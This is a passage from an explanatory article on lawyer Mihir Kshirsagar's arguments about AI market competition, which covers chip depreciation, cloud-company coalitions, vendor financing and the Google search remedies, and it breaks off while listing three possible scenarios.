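# Mihir Kshirsagar on AI competition policy and consumer protection

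## Who Mihir Kshirsagar is and the law he works with

Mihir Kshirsagar is a lawyer who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). His central claim about AI markets is that a few large cloud companies, and the AI developers they finance, may sign up business customers at prices that do not yet reflect the cost of frequently replacing AI chips. By the time prices reflect that cost, those customers may find it too expensive to leave. He also doubts that AI startups will end Google's dominance of internet search.

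Mihir Kshirsagar is a former antitrust and consumer protection litigator, according to his author page at ProMarket, a competition policy magazine. Antitrust law protects competition between firms, while consumer protection law deals with how a firm treats its buyers, whether or not it has rivals. His arguments about AI draw on both, though the best-documented part of his practice is in consumer protection.

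After graduating from Harvard in 2000, Kshirsagar began his career as a policy analyst at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group in Washington. In early 2003 the US government was planning CAPPS II, a computer system that would search commercial and government databases to flag airline passengers as possible threats. Kshirsagar warned in the Los Angeles Times article *New Plan to Screen Passengers Defended* that it could turn an airport into "an all-purpose police stop". Lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act had forced the government to release records on the watch lists it already used. He told In These Times, for *What's Your 'Risk Score'?*, that the errors in them were "very, very significant". EPIC argued on its *Passenger Profiling* page that the debate had to begin with more openness from the agency behind CAPPS II.

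Kshirsagar earned a law degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 2006, then worked on antitrust, securities and commercial disputes at two New York firms, Cravath, Swaine & Moore and Cahill Gordon & Reindel. He then joined the New York Attorney General's Bureau of Internet and Technology, which brings the state's cases against technology companies. He has also lectured at the Wharton School, where, according to Wharton's *Mihir Kshirsagar*, he taught a course on accountability for AI and other automated decisions.

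### The Charter case

His staff biography, CITP's *Mihir Kshirsagar*, describes him as lead trial counsel at the bureau and says he obtained "one of the largest consumer payouts in the State's history". It does not name the case, but it very probably means the state's suit against Charter Communications, the cable company that sells internet service as Spectrum. The New York Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Remand* (2017) lists Kshirsagar among six lawyers for the state. Charter settled in December 2018, and the state believed the refunds were the largest payout to consumers by any internet provider in US history. Kshirsagar moved to Princeton less than four months later. The size, subject and dates of the case fit the biography, but the brief does not show what each lawyer did.

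The state sued on 1 February 2017, after a sixteen-month investigation. Most of the conduct was by Time Warner Cable, which had merged into Charter the year before. The Attorney General alleged that the company had sold internet speeds, and smooth access to services such as Netflix, that it knew it could not deliver.

The speed problems arose partly because households on a cable network share capacity. Stop the Cap!'s *Internal Company Documents Suggest Time Warner Cable Intentionally Deceived Customers* (2017), a consumer group's analysis of the complaint, said that an average group of 340 subscribers usually shared eight channels of about 38 megabits per second (Mbps) each, or 304 Mbps in total. Four customers making full use of a 50 Mbps plan would leave 104 Mbps for the other 336, and six would leave 4 Mbps for everyone else. The company could have split the groups or added channels,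 but the state alleged that it delayed doing so to save money.

Old equipment made things worse. By the state's count, 900,000 subscribers had modems that could use only one channel, and the company charged up to $10 a month for these modems. Many customers on the fastest plans also had wireless routers that rarely exceeded 100 Mbps.

Much of the evidence came from the company's own files. In a 2013 presentation, staff reported that 75% of the modems on the 20 Mbps plan fell short of the required standard, and that the company was still handing them out "due to budget constraints". Managers later considered posting a new modem to every affected customer, but chose to make customers ask for one. An internal presentation put the saving at $45 million. In speed tests, customers on the 300 Mbps plan averaged 85 Mbps, according to the International Business Times.

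Charter told the Associated Press (2017) that it was disappointed to be sued over promises Time Warner Cable had made before the merger, and that it had already invested heavily in upgrades. In court it made a stronger argument, that the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) own speed tests, run with volunteer households, regularly showed speeds at or above those advertised. The state replied that the company had manipulated the results. According to the complaint, it gave the volunteers new modems first and told its staff to give them "VIP treatment". If that is right, the FCC's results were less accurate for other customers than for the volunteers.

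After failing to move the case to federal court, Charter asked the state court to dismiss it, arguing among other things that "up to" a given speed promises only a maximum. The trial judge, O. Peter Sherwood, rejected this argument in *People v Charter Communications, Inc* (2018). New York courts look at the overall impression an advertisement leaves, and Charter's had also promised speeds "consistently" and "without slowdowns". The alleged obstacles were also within the company's control. A federal court had accepted the "up to" defence from Time Warner Cable in an earlier case, but Sherwood distinguished that case because the customers had complained only about particular applications, such as Skype. An appeals court upheld his ruling in June 2018.

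None of this was a finding that Charter had deceived anyone. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Charter settled before the allegations were tested at trial.

The Post-Journal's *State AG Announces Record Settlement With Charter* (2018) put the settlement at $174.2 million, but only $62.5 million of that was cash. More than 700,000 subscribers were to get $75 to $150 each. The rest was free streaming services and premium channels for about 2.2 million subscribers. These were counted at retail price, which probably overstates both what they cost Charter and what they were worth to subscribers who hadn't chosen to buy them. For a customer who had rented an obsolete modem at $10 a month, the refund covered 7.5 to 15 months' rent. Charter also had to describe its advertised speeds as "wired" and back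 them with regular tests.

One part of the complaint relates more closely to Kshirsagar's later interest in competition. The state alleged that Time Warner Cable let its connections with Netflix and other content companies become so congested that subscribers' screens froze, then made those companies pay for upgrades. The legal claim was about what the company had told subscribers, but its leverage over content companies came from controlling the connection to subscribers' homes. One research question Kshirsagar lists on his website is how to keep the power of "online gatekeepers" in check.

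### The Princeton clinic

Kshirsagar has led the clinic since it opened in April 2019 with money from an anonymous donor. Law schools have long run clinics where students learn by working on real cases. CITP set out to do the same for technologists by having students and researchers work on questions that governments are currently deciding. It describes the work as nonpartisan.

The clinic's work involves people ranging from undergraduates to senior computer scientists. A summer fellowship gives students nearing the end of their degrees experience in public interest work in federal, state and local government. On particular projects, Kshirsagar and the clinic's other staff write with researchers who know the technology. In 2022, for example, eight people signed the clinic's comments on commercial surveillance, and five people, including network specialists, wrote a submission on internet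 routing security.

Much of the clinic's output consists of comments, the written submissions that US agencies invite before they make rules or set policy. The clinic also files amicus briefs, in which someone outside a lawsuit offers the court information or argument. Its first was in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations. Technical briefings explain a technology to regulators in plain language. Kshirsagar and Stephanie T. Nguyen wrote one on device fingerprinting, a way of recognising a user's device without cookies. Some work begins with a student's own research. Yash Parikh, a computer science student, found that a Missouri government website about Covid vaccines was sending visitors' data to TikTok, and wrote up the finding with Kshirsagar.

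The clinic has also held private meetings. In late 2019 it spent a day with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, discussing "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

Kshirsagar made his best-known arguments about AI in informal posts on CITP's blog, Freedom to Tinker, rather than in journal articles or responses to regulators' requests. When he returned to his claim about the lifespan of AI chips two months later, he called it "provocative."

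### The legal tests

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids firms from monopolizing a market, but having a monopoly is legal, and so is charging high prices because of it. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a plaintiff has to prove that the firm has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. Lawyers call a claim that a firm illegally kept its power "monopoly maintenance".

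The standard example is Microsoft, whose Windows system ran on more than 90% of Intel-compatible personal computers in the 1990s. Netscape's web browser was a threat because programmers might one day write software for the browser rather than for a particular operating system. Microsoft used restrictive contracts with computer makers and internet providers, among other tactics, to keep the browser from reaching users. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that this was unlawful maintenance of the Windows monopoly, even though nobody could show that Netscape would have succeeded. Courts have since applied the same law to Google's search business.

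Section 2 does not easily address concerns about several cloud companies at once, because it is mainly about a single dominant firm and courts have generally refused to add independent rivals' market shares together. A company also does not violate it just because customers stay to avoid the expense of moving. Anyone suing under section 2 on Kshirsagar's theory would need to show that one company dominates a particular market and has done something to shut rivals out, for instance through its contracts. The antitrust provisions on agreements between firms and on buying stakes in other companies may better suit the ties between cloud companies and AI developers.

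A company can violate consumer protection law without being a monopoly. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices, with separate tests for unfairness and deception.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. In 2003 EPIC, Kshirsagar's former employer, complained to the FTC about the airline JetBlue. JetBlue had promised on its website not to share customers' personal information, then passed passenger data to a contractor. FindLaw's *Airline Passenger Profiling Based on Private Sector Data* explained that EPIC based its complaint on the contradiction between JetBlue's promise and its conduct.

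A practice can be unfair without a false statement if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2016 a federal court found that Amazon's billing of parents for their children's in-app purchases without the parents' consent met this test. In a dispute over AI contracts, avoidability is likely to be the hard part, because a business that compared several offers before signing with a cloud company will struggle to argue that it had no choice. Many of the customers in Kshirsagar's argument are businesses of that kind.

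State attorneys general enforce similar laws and can often get money back for residents directly. New York's Charter case involved three such statutes. One lets the attorney general sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, and the other two prohibit deceptive practices and false advertising. New York courts also give weight to the FTC's views on what counts as deception. In an earlier case, the state pursued a credit card company that had advertised limits of "up to" $2,500 when the actual limits were often below $400. The court held that a reasonable consumer would think $2,500 was a typical limit.

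### The layers of the AI industry

Kshirsagar's competition arguments concern generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. Like many others, he describes the industry as a "stack" of layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure, which consists of chips and the cloud data centres that house them. The largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are known as hyperscalers. The middle layer is the models, the trained systems that generate the output. The top layer is applications, where businesses build models into products and daily operations. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a paper published by Vanderbilt University, counts four layers because it treats chips and cloud separately. Its example is ChatGPT, an application that runs on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres.

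Application companies pay model developers for access to models, and the developers pay for computing power. But firms also operate across these layers. Google has its own chips, cloud, models and applications. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point out in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that model developers also build, buy and invest in applications, so they compete with their own customers.

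Kshirsagar has offered a financial reason for that move. In a January 2026 article quoted in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*, he argued that if competition leaves thin margins on models, developers will "need application-layer revenue to justify the capital expenditure" on data centres, chips and energy. How much revenue they need depends heavily on how long the chips last.

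## How chip lifespans could distort competition in AI

In October 2025 Kshirsagar argued in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post on Freedom to Tinker, that the AI industry was counting on its chips to last about twice as long as they would. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which train and run AI models. He put their useful life at one to three years, while the companies that buy them spread the cost over five or six. He and his colleague Felix Chen developed the argument in a draft paper the same month, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*.

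Kshirsagar argues that assuming a longer life for chips lowers the cost a cloud company reports each year, so the business looks more profitable and investors supply money on better terms. The company can then rent computing power cheaply to the model developer it has financed, and the developer can charge business customers less than it could if it paid the full cost of replacing the chips. His main example of such a pair, which he calls a coalition, is Microsoft and OpenAI. He expected the true costs to show up in the accounts after three to six years, when customers would find it hard to leave. He also wrote that he was "open to being wrong" and asked for corrections.

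### How long the chips last

The evidence on physical wear comes from one unnamed Google architect, who estimated that GPUs running at 60–70% of capacity, which is normal for AI work, last one to two years and three at most. Kshirsagar wrote that technical analyses had "converged" on one to three years, but Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traced the claim to a single 2024 post quoting that architect.

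Records from large computing centres suggest that chips last much longer. The Delta supercomputer had 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020, and 608 of the newer H100s. Zeoli calculates that its operators replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year, though the H100 figure is rough because it is based on only two cards in five months. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025), which also quotes Kshirsagar, gives a much higher failure rate of 9% a year. That figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, and Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions to the job, most of which need only a restart. Even if 9% of chips failed each year, three-quarters would still work after three years and more than half after six.

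Obsolescence is a better argument, because a chip that still works can lose its customers. Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, is four to five times faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished model). Kshirsagar and Chen estimate that a three-year-old H100 costs about five times as much per unit of output.

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates later lent this some support. By his figures, which Tully (2026) reported in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, an H100 made $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. But Brightman counts depreciation and the cost of capital as expenses. The fourth-year loss may mean that the chip was a bad investment, but an owner who has already paid for it does better to keep it running as long as the rental income covers power and space.

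Some of the disagreement over chip lifespans comes from how the chips are used. David Bader, a data scientist, told Duffy for *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* that GPUs can train models for 18 to 24 months and then handle inference for about five more years. If so, Kshirsagar's range is about right for training but much too short for the chip's whole working life.

His other number, the five or six years in company accounts, is right. That range is now usual among the large cloud companies, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). The draft paper's list doesn't support this, since it gives four to six years for Microsoft, five for Amazon and Meta, and four for Google. But Amazon had moved its servers from five years to six in January 2024, then returned some to five a year later because AI technology was moving so fast. Meta went to five and a half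 in 2025.

Cooper doesn't find these estimates unreasonable. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can properly choose different lives for the same chip. A company that overestimates a chip's life may also have to take a charge later, as Amazon did when it recorded about $920 million for equipment it retired early.

### The size of the gap

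Kshirsagar and Chen describe a company that spends $100 billion a year on AI infrastructure, half of it on computing hardware. The $50 billion of hardware costs $16.7 billion a year if spread over three years, but $8.3 billion a year if spread over six. They call the difference, also $8.3 billion a year, a "capital subsidy". For an industry spending about $300 billion in 2025, they estimate the subsidy at $25 billion a year, or $75 billion over three years.

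This example follows a single year's purchase. The table extends it by assuming the company buys $50 billion of hardware every year. That calculation is not in their paper.

| Year | Depreciation over three years ($bn) | Depreciation over six years ($bn) | Gap ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 41.7 | 8.3 |
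| 6 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

By year six the company is depreciating six purchases at once, each at a sixth of $50 billion a year. The total is the same as for three purchases at a third each, so the gap closes, which fits Kshirsagar's window of three to six years. The $75 billion figure for the industry is too low because it leaves out everything bought after 2025. If the same purchases are repeated each year, the industry's gap over the first three years totals $150 billion.

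If spending keeps growing, the gap never closes, because the newest purchases outweigh the older ones. At 50% growth a year, the gap settles at about a quarter of each year's hardware purchases. Actual growth has been faster. By Zeoli's count, the four largest buyers spent about $230 billion on all capital projects in 2024 and $380 billion in 2025, and planned about $670 billion for 2026. Any understatement of costs would therefore last as long as the boom, then reduce profits once spending levelled off.

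The result depends heavily on the assumption that chips last three years. If they last five, the first-year gap falls from $8.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The result also depends on resale value, because a company that plans to sell its chips should depreciate only the part of the price it doesn't expect to recover. If it expected to recover a quarter of the price after three years, the $8.3 billion gap would halve.

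### Is it a subsidy?

"Subsidy" is a misleading word for this because depreciation changes reported profit but involves no cash payment. The company in the example pays $50 billion for its chips whichever depreciation schedule it uses, and investors can see that spending. Chang (2026) reported in *AI's payback math* that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative over the twelve months to June 2026.

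The accounts could still help a coalition if investors took the profits at face value and so supplied capital more cheaply. But this advantage shrinks as more investors allow for shorter chip lives, and Kshirsagar and Chen report that analysts were already doing so. Barclays had cut its earnings forecasts by up to 10%, and Goldman Sachs had adjusted its valuations.

Kshirsagar argued that outsiders cannot match prices that rest on six-year depreciation, but independent companies can use the same accounting. Stephen Balaban, chief technology officer of the independent cloud company Lambda, said in an interview quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* that most of the industry uses about six years. Shorter chip lifespans might even hurt smaller firms more than larger ones. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told AFP that he was worried about Oracle and CoreWeave, which had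 borrowed heavily to buy chips, but not about Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The three giants' large profits from other businesses could pay for years of low AI prices under any depreciation schedule. Those profits would be a stronger basis for Kshirsagar's concern than their depreciation accounting, though the argument would need evidence that the companies are selling below cost.

One version of the accounting complaint doesn't depend on chips having short lives. Chips earn most when they are new. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 will earn about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. Charging the same depreciation every year therefore makes a fleet of mostly new chips look more profitable than it will be later. He estimates that rapid growth adds about ten percentage points to reported margins, and that this increase disappears when growth stops.

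### From $800 billion to $1.5 trillion

Kshirsagar also cited an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that AI companies would fall $800 billion short of the revenue they need in 2030. He and Chen calculated that realistic chip lifespans would raise the shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion, although most of that increase is unrelated to chip lifespans.

In *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), Bain calculated that spending $500 billion a year on data centres would require $2 trillion in annual revenue, based on the share of revenue that cloud companies can sustainably invest. Even if businesses moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI, revenue would still fall $800 billion short. The calculation does not include depreciation.

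Kshirsagar and Chen describe Bain's method differently. Their version uses capital spending of $250–300 billion, a required return of 15–20% and AI revenue of $200–300 billion. They add $40–50 billion a year for faster chip replacement and divide the total by the required return to get the revenue the industry needs.

Their formula gives a large gap even without the extra replacement cost. At the middle of each range, $275 billion divided by 17.5% is $1.57 trillion, and subtracting $250 billion of revenue leaves a gap of $1.32 trillion. Adding the replacement cost raises the gap to $1.58 trillion. So only about $260 billion, or a third, of the $780 billion increase comes from depreciation. The rest comes from using a different method from Bain's.

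The formula doesn't make sense in any case. A 20% return on $300 billion is $60 billion of profit, and dividing $300 billion by 20% does not give a revenue target. Under the formula, the required revenue falls when investors demand a higher return, from $2 trillion at 15% to $1.5 trillion at 20%. Bain's ratio is four dollars of revenue for each dollar of capital spending. At that ratio, an extra $40–50 billion of spending would add $160–200 billion to the gap, bringing it to about $1 trillion.

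The inputs are now out of date. The four largest buyers plan to spend more in 2026 than the $500 billion a year that Bain expected the world to need by 2030, and Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion of that. Revenue has also risen quickly. Microsoft reported in spring 2026 that its AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year, up 123%. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion by the spring, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. These sums are still small next to the spending, so Kshirsagar's question to Duffy, "Where's the revenue going to come in", remains fair.

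### The market for old chips

Nvidia replied to critics of chip lifespan estimates by pointing to the second-hand market. A chip too slow to train the newest models can run finished ones, and after that it can do general scientific computing. By then the critics included the investor Michael Burry, who estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

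Kshirsagar accepted the logic in principle but doubted that the market could absorb so many chips. In Princeton CITP's December 2025 *AI Chip Lifespans*, he noted that Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year. The likely buyers of old chips had not grown nearly as fast, and most businesses rent computing power instead of owning it.

He also expected new chips to push down the price of old ones, just as Tesla's price cuts on new cars had lowered the price of used Teslas. A data centre that cannot get more electricity also has a reason to replace old chips that still work, because new ones would earn more from the same power.

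His third argument was that strong demand for old chips would have kept rents high, but rents had collapsed. The hourly rent for an H100 had fallen from more than $8 at its peak to $2.10 by mid-December 2025, and the rent for an A100 was $1.35. He concluded that renters were paying little more than the cost of running the chips.

The prices don't support that conclusion. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running either chip at about $0.40 an hour, so an H100 rented at $2.10 an hour was earning about five times its running cost. An H100 that cost $40,000, including its share of other equipment, would take nearly four years to pay for itself at that rent if it were in use 70% of the time. That is a poor return on a new chip, but the chip is far from worthless.

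The research firm Alpine Macro had its own objections, which Ma (2025) summarised in *What happens to old AI chips?*. It said that better software had made the five-year-old A100 two to three times faster than at launch, and that inference can often run on a larger number of old chips instead of the latest hardware. It also expected Chinese demand to continue, through the black market if necessary, though a listed company can hardly base its accounts on black-market sales.

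Rents for one-year H100 contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and some customers renewed at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. An index of actual transactions was at $2.74 in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In August, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, nine years after the chip's launch.

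Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median advertised rent for the oldest group of chips fell by 40% between October 2024 and November 2026, from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

H100s bought in 2023 have now reached the three-year lifespan Kshirsagar gave them, and they rent for more than when he wrote. This is strong evidence against his estimate for that generation. But chips were scarce in 2026, and he was predicting the effects of a glut. MBI Deep Dives argued that old chips would be much cheaper to rent if AI coding tools had not taken off, and that even the companies renting them out cannot foresee demand three to five years ahead. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warned that working old chips do not prove the accounting right. The much larger numbers of chips bought in 2025 and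 2026 are not yet three years old.

### Vendor financing and what a bust would leave behind

Kshirsagar was also concerned about vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to its customers or invests in them. Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave, a stake worth around $3 billion in June 2025. CoreWeave had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia GPUs for about $7.5 billion, and had contracts worth $22.4 billion to supply computing power to OpenAI. Nvidia had also invested in OpenAI, and in September 2025 it announced a further $100 billion commitment. Money that Nvidia invested could return to it as payment for chips, which makes it hard to tell how many chips customers would buy without its help.

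Kshirsagar wrote that essentially all the money Nvidia put into CoreWeave had come back as revenue. That may be true, but Nvidia's investment was a minor part of CoreWeave's spending. The $3 billion figure is the value of Nvidia's stake, not the price Nvidia paid for it, and even that is less than half of what CoreWeave spent on the chips.

Kshirsagar's precedent is the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent customers money to buy their equipment. Lucent, one of the largest, committed $8.1 billion, or 24% of its annual revenue. Forty-seven local telephone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and Lucent wrote off $3.5 billion in loans. Kshirsagar put Nvidia's investments and commitments at $110 billion, or 67% of its $165 billion revenue.

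Nearly all of that $110 billion appears to be the commitment to OpenAI. Without it, Nvidia's exposure would be about 6% of revenue, a quarter of Lucent's. The 67% figure therefore depends on whether Nvidia invests the full $100 billion, and how quickly. Kshirsagar also noted that nobody had alleged fraud in the AI deals, whereas some of the telecom cases involved it.

When the telecom companies went bust, they left behind fibre-optic cable that lasts for decades, and new firms bought it cheaply and used it to compete. Kshirsagar and Chen argue that newcomers could not do the same with AI chips, because a firm that bought abandoned H100s in 2027 would face established companies whose chips were four to five times faster.

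This argument also depends on the chips having short lives. A newcomer could make good use of old chips that earn several times their running costs, particularly if it bought them at bankruptcy prices, though a bust would lower rents too. In the breakdown Kshirsagar and Chen use, 25% of AI infrastructure spending goes on power and cooling and 15% on construction. Newcomers could also take over a failed company's buildings and grid connections, but they would still need money to fill the buildings with current chips.

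### The disclosure proposal

Outsiders cannot answer most of these questions from published accounts, so Kshirsagar and Chen propose requiring companies to disclose more. The requirement would apply to any AI infrastructure project that gets government support. They count tax incentives, access to the power grid and regulatory approval as support, so it would cover nearly all large data centres.

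Companies would have to state how long they expect their hardware to last, how that compares with their depreciation schedules, and what replacements will cost over five to ten years. They would also report the revenue they need, any investment by their suppliers, the terms on which cloud companies supply model developers, and how hard it is for customers to switch. Kshirsagar and Chen believe regulators could require these disclosures without new legislation, but they do not say which agency would do so or under what law.

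The proposal is useful whether or not chips last only three years. Rajgopal, who also wants companies to disclose more, separates three questions: whether a company spreads its costs over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up, and whether its investments earn more than they cost to fund. Disclosing chips' expected lifespans and replacement costs would help investors answer the first two. A competition authority would mainly need the terms of deals between cloud companies and model developers, which would show whether developers get computing power below cost. Companies also have the strongest commercial reasons to keep those terms secret.

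## How dominant companies could keep customers and capture the gains from AI

If cloud companies are underpricing AI to win customers, lasting harm to competition depends on those customers staying after prices rise. Kshirsagar argues that they will stay, citing mainly the US case against Google's search business, whose users stayed even though they could leave in a few clicks.

### The Google search case

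In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google handled nearly 90% of US searches in 2020, while Microsoft's Bing handled about 6%. Google had been paying Apple, phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers to make it the only preset search engine on their products. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), these payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times Google's other search costs combined.

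About half of US searches went through default placements that Google had paid for. Each search generates data on which results people click, and a company with more of this data can give better answers. Better answers attract more users and advertising, and Google spent part of the revenue on the next round of deals. Its rivals received too few searches to improve their results enough to compete.

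In September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive deals but let Google keep paying to be the default. His final judgment that December limited each deal, including those for Google's AI app, to one year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). Google must also give qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, a one-time copy of parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results. These competitors can also license its search results and text ads for five years. They can use Google's results for at most 40% of their queries in the first year, and the limit falls each year after that. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

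Mehta expected AI companies to provide much of the missing competition. They were richer and technically stronger than earlier challengers, which gave him "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution". The rise of AI made continued payments "more palatable" to him, and he said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover. But he refused to ban the payments mainly because he feared harm to the companies that receive them, and he refused to break off Chrome because he thought the link between Google's conduct and its monopoly was too weak to justify it. Kshirsagar was therefore only partly right when he argued in an article for ProMarket that the expected competition from AI was the reason for such mild remedies.

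### Six barriers for AI startups

Kshirsagar's article tests Mehta's hope against six barriers that AI startups would have to overcome.

**Scale.** Kshirsagar put the cost of training a leading model at $100 million to $1 billion, and OpenAI's operating costs in 2024 at more than $5 billion, mostly for the computing power to answer users. He concluded that only companies with large clouds or very large search revenues can sustain these costs. But training a model slightly behind the leaders is much cheaper. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research, and that V3 far outperformed GPT-4, which cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. A company that trains its model cheaply would still have to pay for the computing power to answer hundreds of millions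 of people for free, so scale is a bigger obstacle in consumer search than in selling AI to businesses.

**Distribution.** Google can still pay Apple more than $20 billion a year for default placement, and few companies can match that. Eight scholars, including the economist Fiona Scott Morton, explained in their *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) why a monopolist should win an auction for default placement. Suppose search earns a monopolist $100 billion a year, but would earn it and a rival $40 billion each if they competed. The monopolist would pay up to $60 billion to keep the rival out, because that is how much it would lose from competition, while the rival would pay at most $40 billion to get in. A rival could still win if it had a much better product or could earn more from each user, which Mehta was counting on.

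**Defaults.** Kshirsagar's best evidence on habit comes from Google's witnesses, who testified that people did not yet use ChatGPT for "the full range of Search needs". Their testimony is more credible because Google had an interest in presenting ChatGPT as a serious rival. Kshirsagar put ChatGPT's audience at over 200 million people a week. By February 2026 it was over 900 million, so a new AI product can reach a very large audience without being the default. But replacing Google is harder. In a February 2026 survey reported in Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning*, 71% of consumers had used Google in the past month to look for products to buy, and 26% had used ChatGPT.

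Google learns from billions of searches a day whether its answers satisfied people. It must share a one-time snapshot of its index, but FindLaw explained that competitors can get data on user behaviour more than once, up to a cap. Kshirsagar's description of the shared data as a one-time snapshot is therefore true only of the index. Competitors still won't have Google's continuous feedback. Goldstein and Salib argue that user data now matters less because developers improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. That method works well for mathematics or code, but it helps less in learning which of ten restaurants a person wanted.

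**Integration.** Google's Gemini assistant can draw on a user's email, calendar and files, while Perplexity, a small AI search company, cannot summarise a user's unread messages. Mehta's order stops Google from requiring phone makers to take its search engine or Gemini to license its other apps, but not from building Gemini into its own products. This may be the largest gap in the remedies.

Publishers want AI companies to pay to license their work, but they also depend on Google for readers. Google can therefore offer traffic as well as money, and a publisher that refuses a deal may fear losing visibility. Kshirsagar's evidence on this point is mostly about incentives, and he gives no example of Google threatening to reduce a publisher's visibility.

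The six barriers are much more serious for Perplexity than for OpenAI, which Kshirsagar lists among the companies that can afford content licences. His case against Mehta is therefore stronger if restoring competition means opening the market to small firms than if one or two rich challengers would be enough. He also said that powerful open models, or an AI service that Apple builds into its own devices, could prove his prediction wrong.

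### The appeal, and Kshirsagar's own tests

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing and licensing orders during the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. Google maintains that it won its position fairly, and argued that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

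The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February. They no longer seek a sale of Chrome and ask only for a ban on search-related payments to distributors. They argue that Mehta should first have decided whether competition could recover without a ban, and that he could consider harm to Apple and others only when choosing between effective remedies. The eight scholars propose a compromise they call "Pay for Half", which would let Google buy default status on only a fraction of devices.

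The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The Justice Department's brief of 21 October still listed no date for the arguments.

Kshirsagar set out questions for judging Mehta's prediction over the six years of the order. One was whether AI startups could reach users without a cloud company behind them. ChatGPT's growth doesn't settle this, because OpenAI had Microsoft's money and data centres. Another was whether standalone products could compete with assistants built into Google's and Microsoft's software. They clearly can as general assistants, though Google's search revenue rose 19% year on year to $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Google could have lost many searches without losing revenue, because most searches carry no ads.

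It is too early to say whether the shared data will help competitors catch up or whether yearly contracts will produce real bidding. Google and the government are still arguing over how to carry out the order, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* shows.

### Business customers and the three scenarios

Kshirsagar thinks business customers will be harder to win away than search users. Switching AI suppliers can take months of engineering. The customer may have to rewrite its instructions to the model, test the results, retrain staff and renew security certifications. It may also owe a penalty for ending a contract early.

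A customer gains from moving only if the savings exceed these costs. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on AI and a rival provider offers the same service for 20% less. If moving costs $500,000, the company needs two and a half years to break even.

Kshirsagar reasons that if people stayed with Google when leaving took a few clicks, businesses facing months of work to switch will be even less likely to leave. But search users stayed partly because many, Mehta found, did not know they had a default search engine or could change it. A company that pays a large AI bill knows who its supplier is and can bargain before signing.

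In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen describe three possible futures:

- **Models keep improving.** Customers choose mainly on quality, and the companies with the most training capacity stay ahead.
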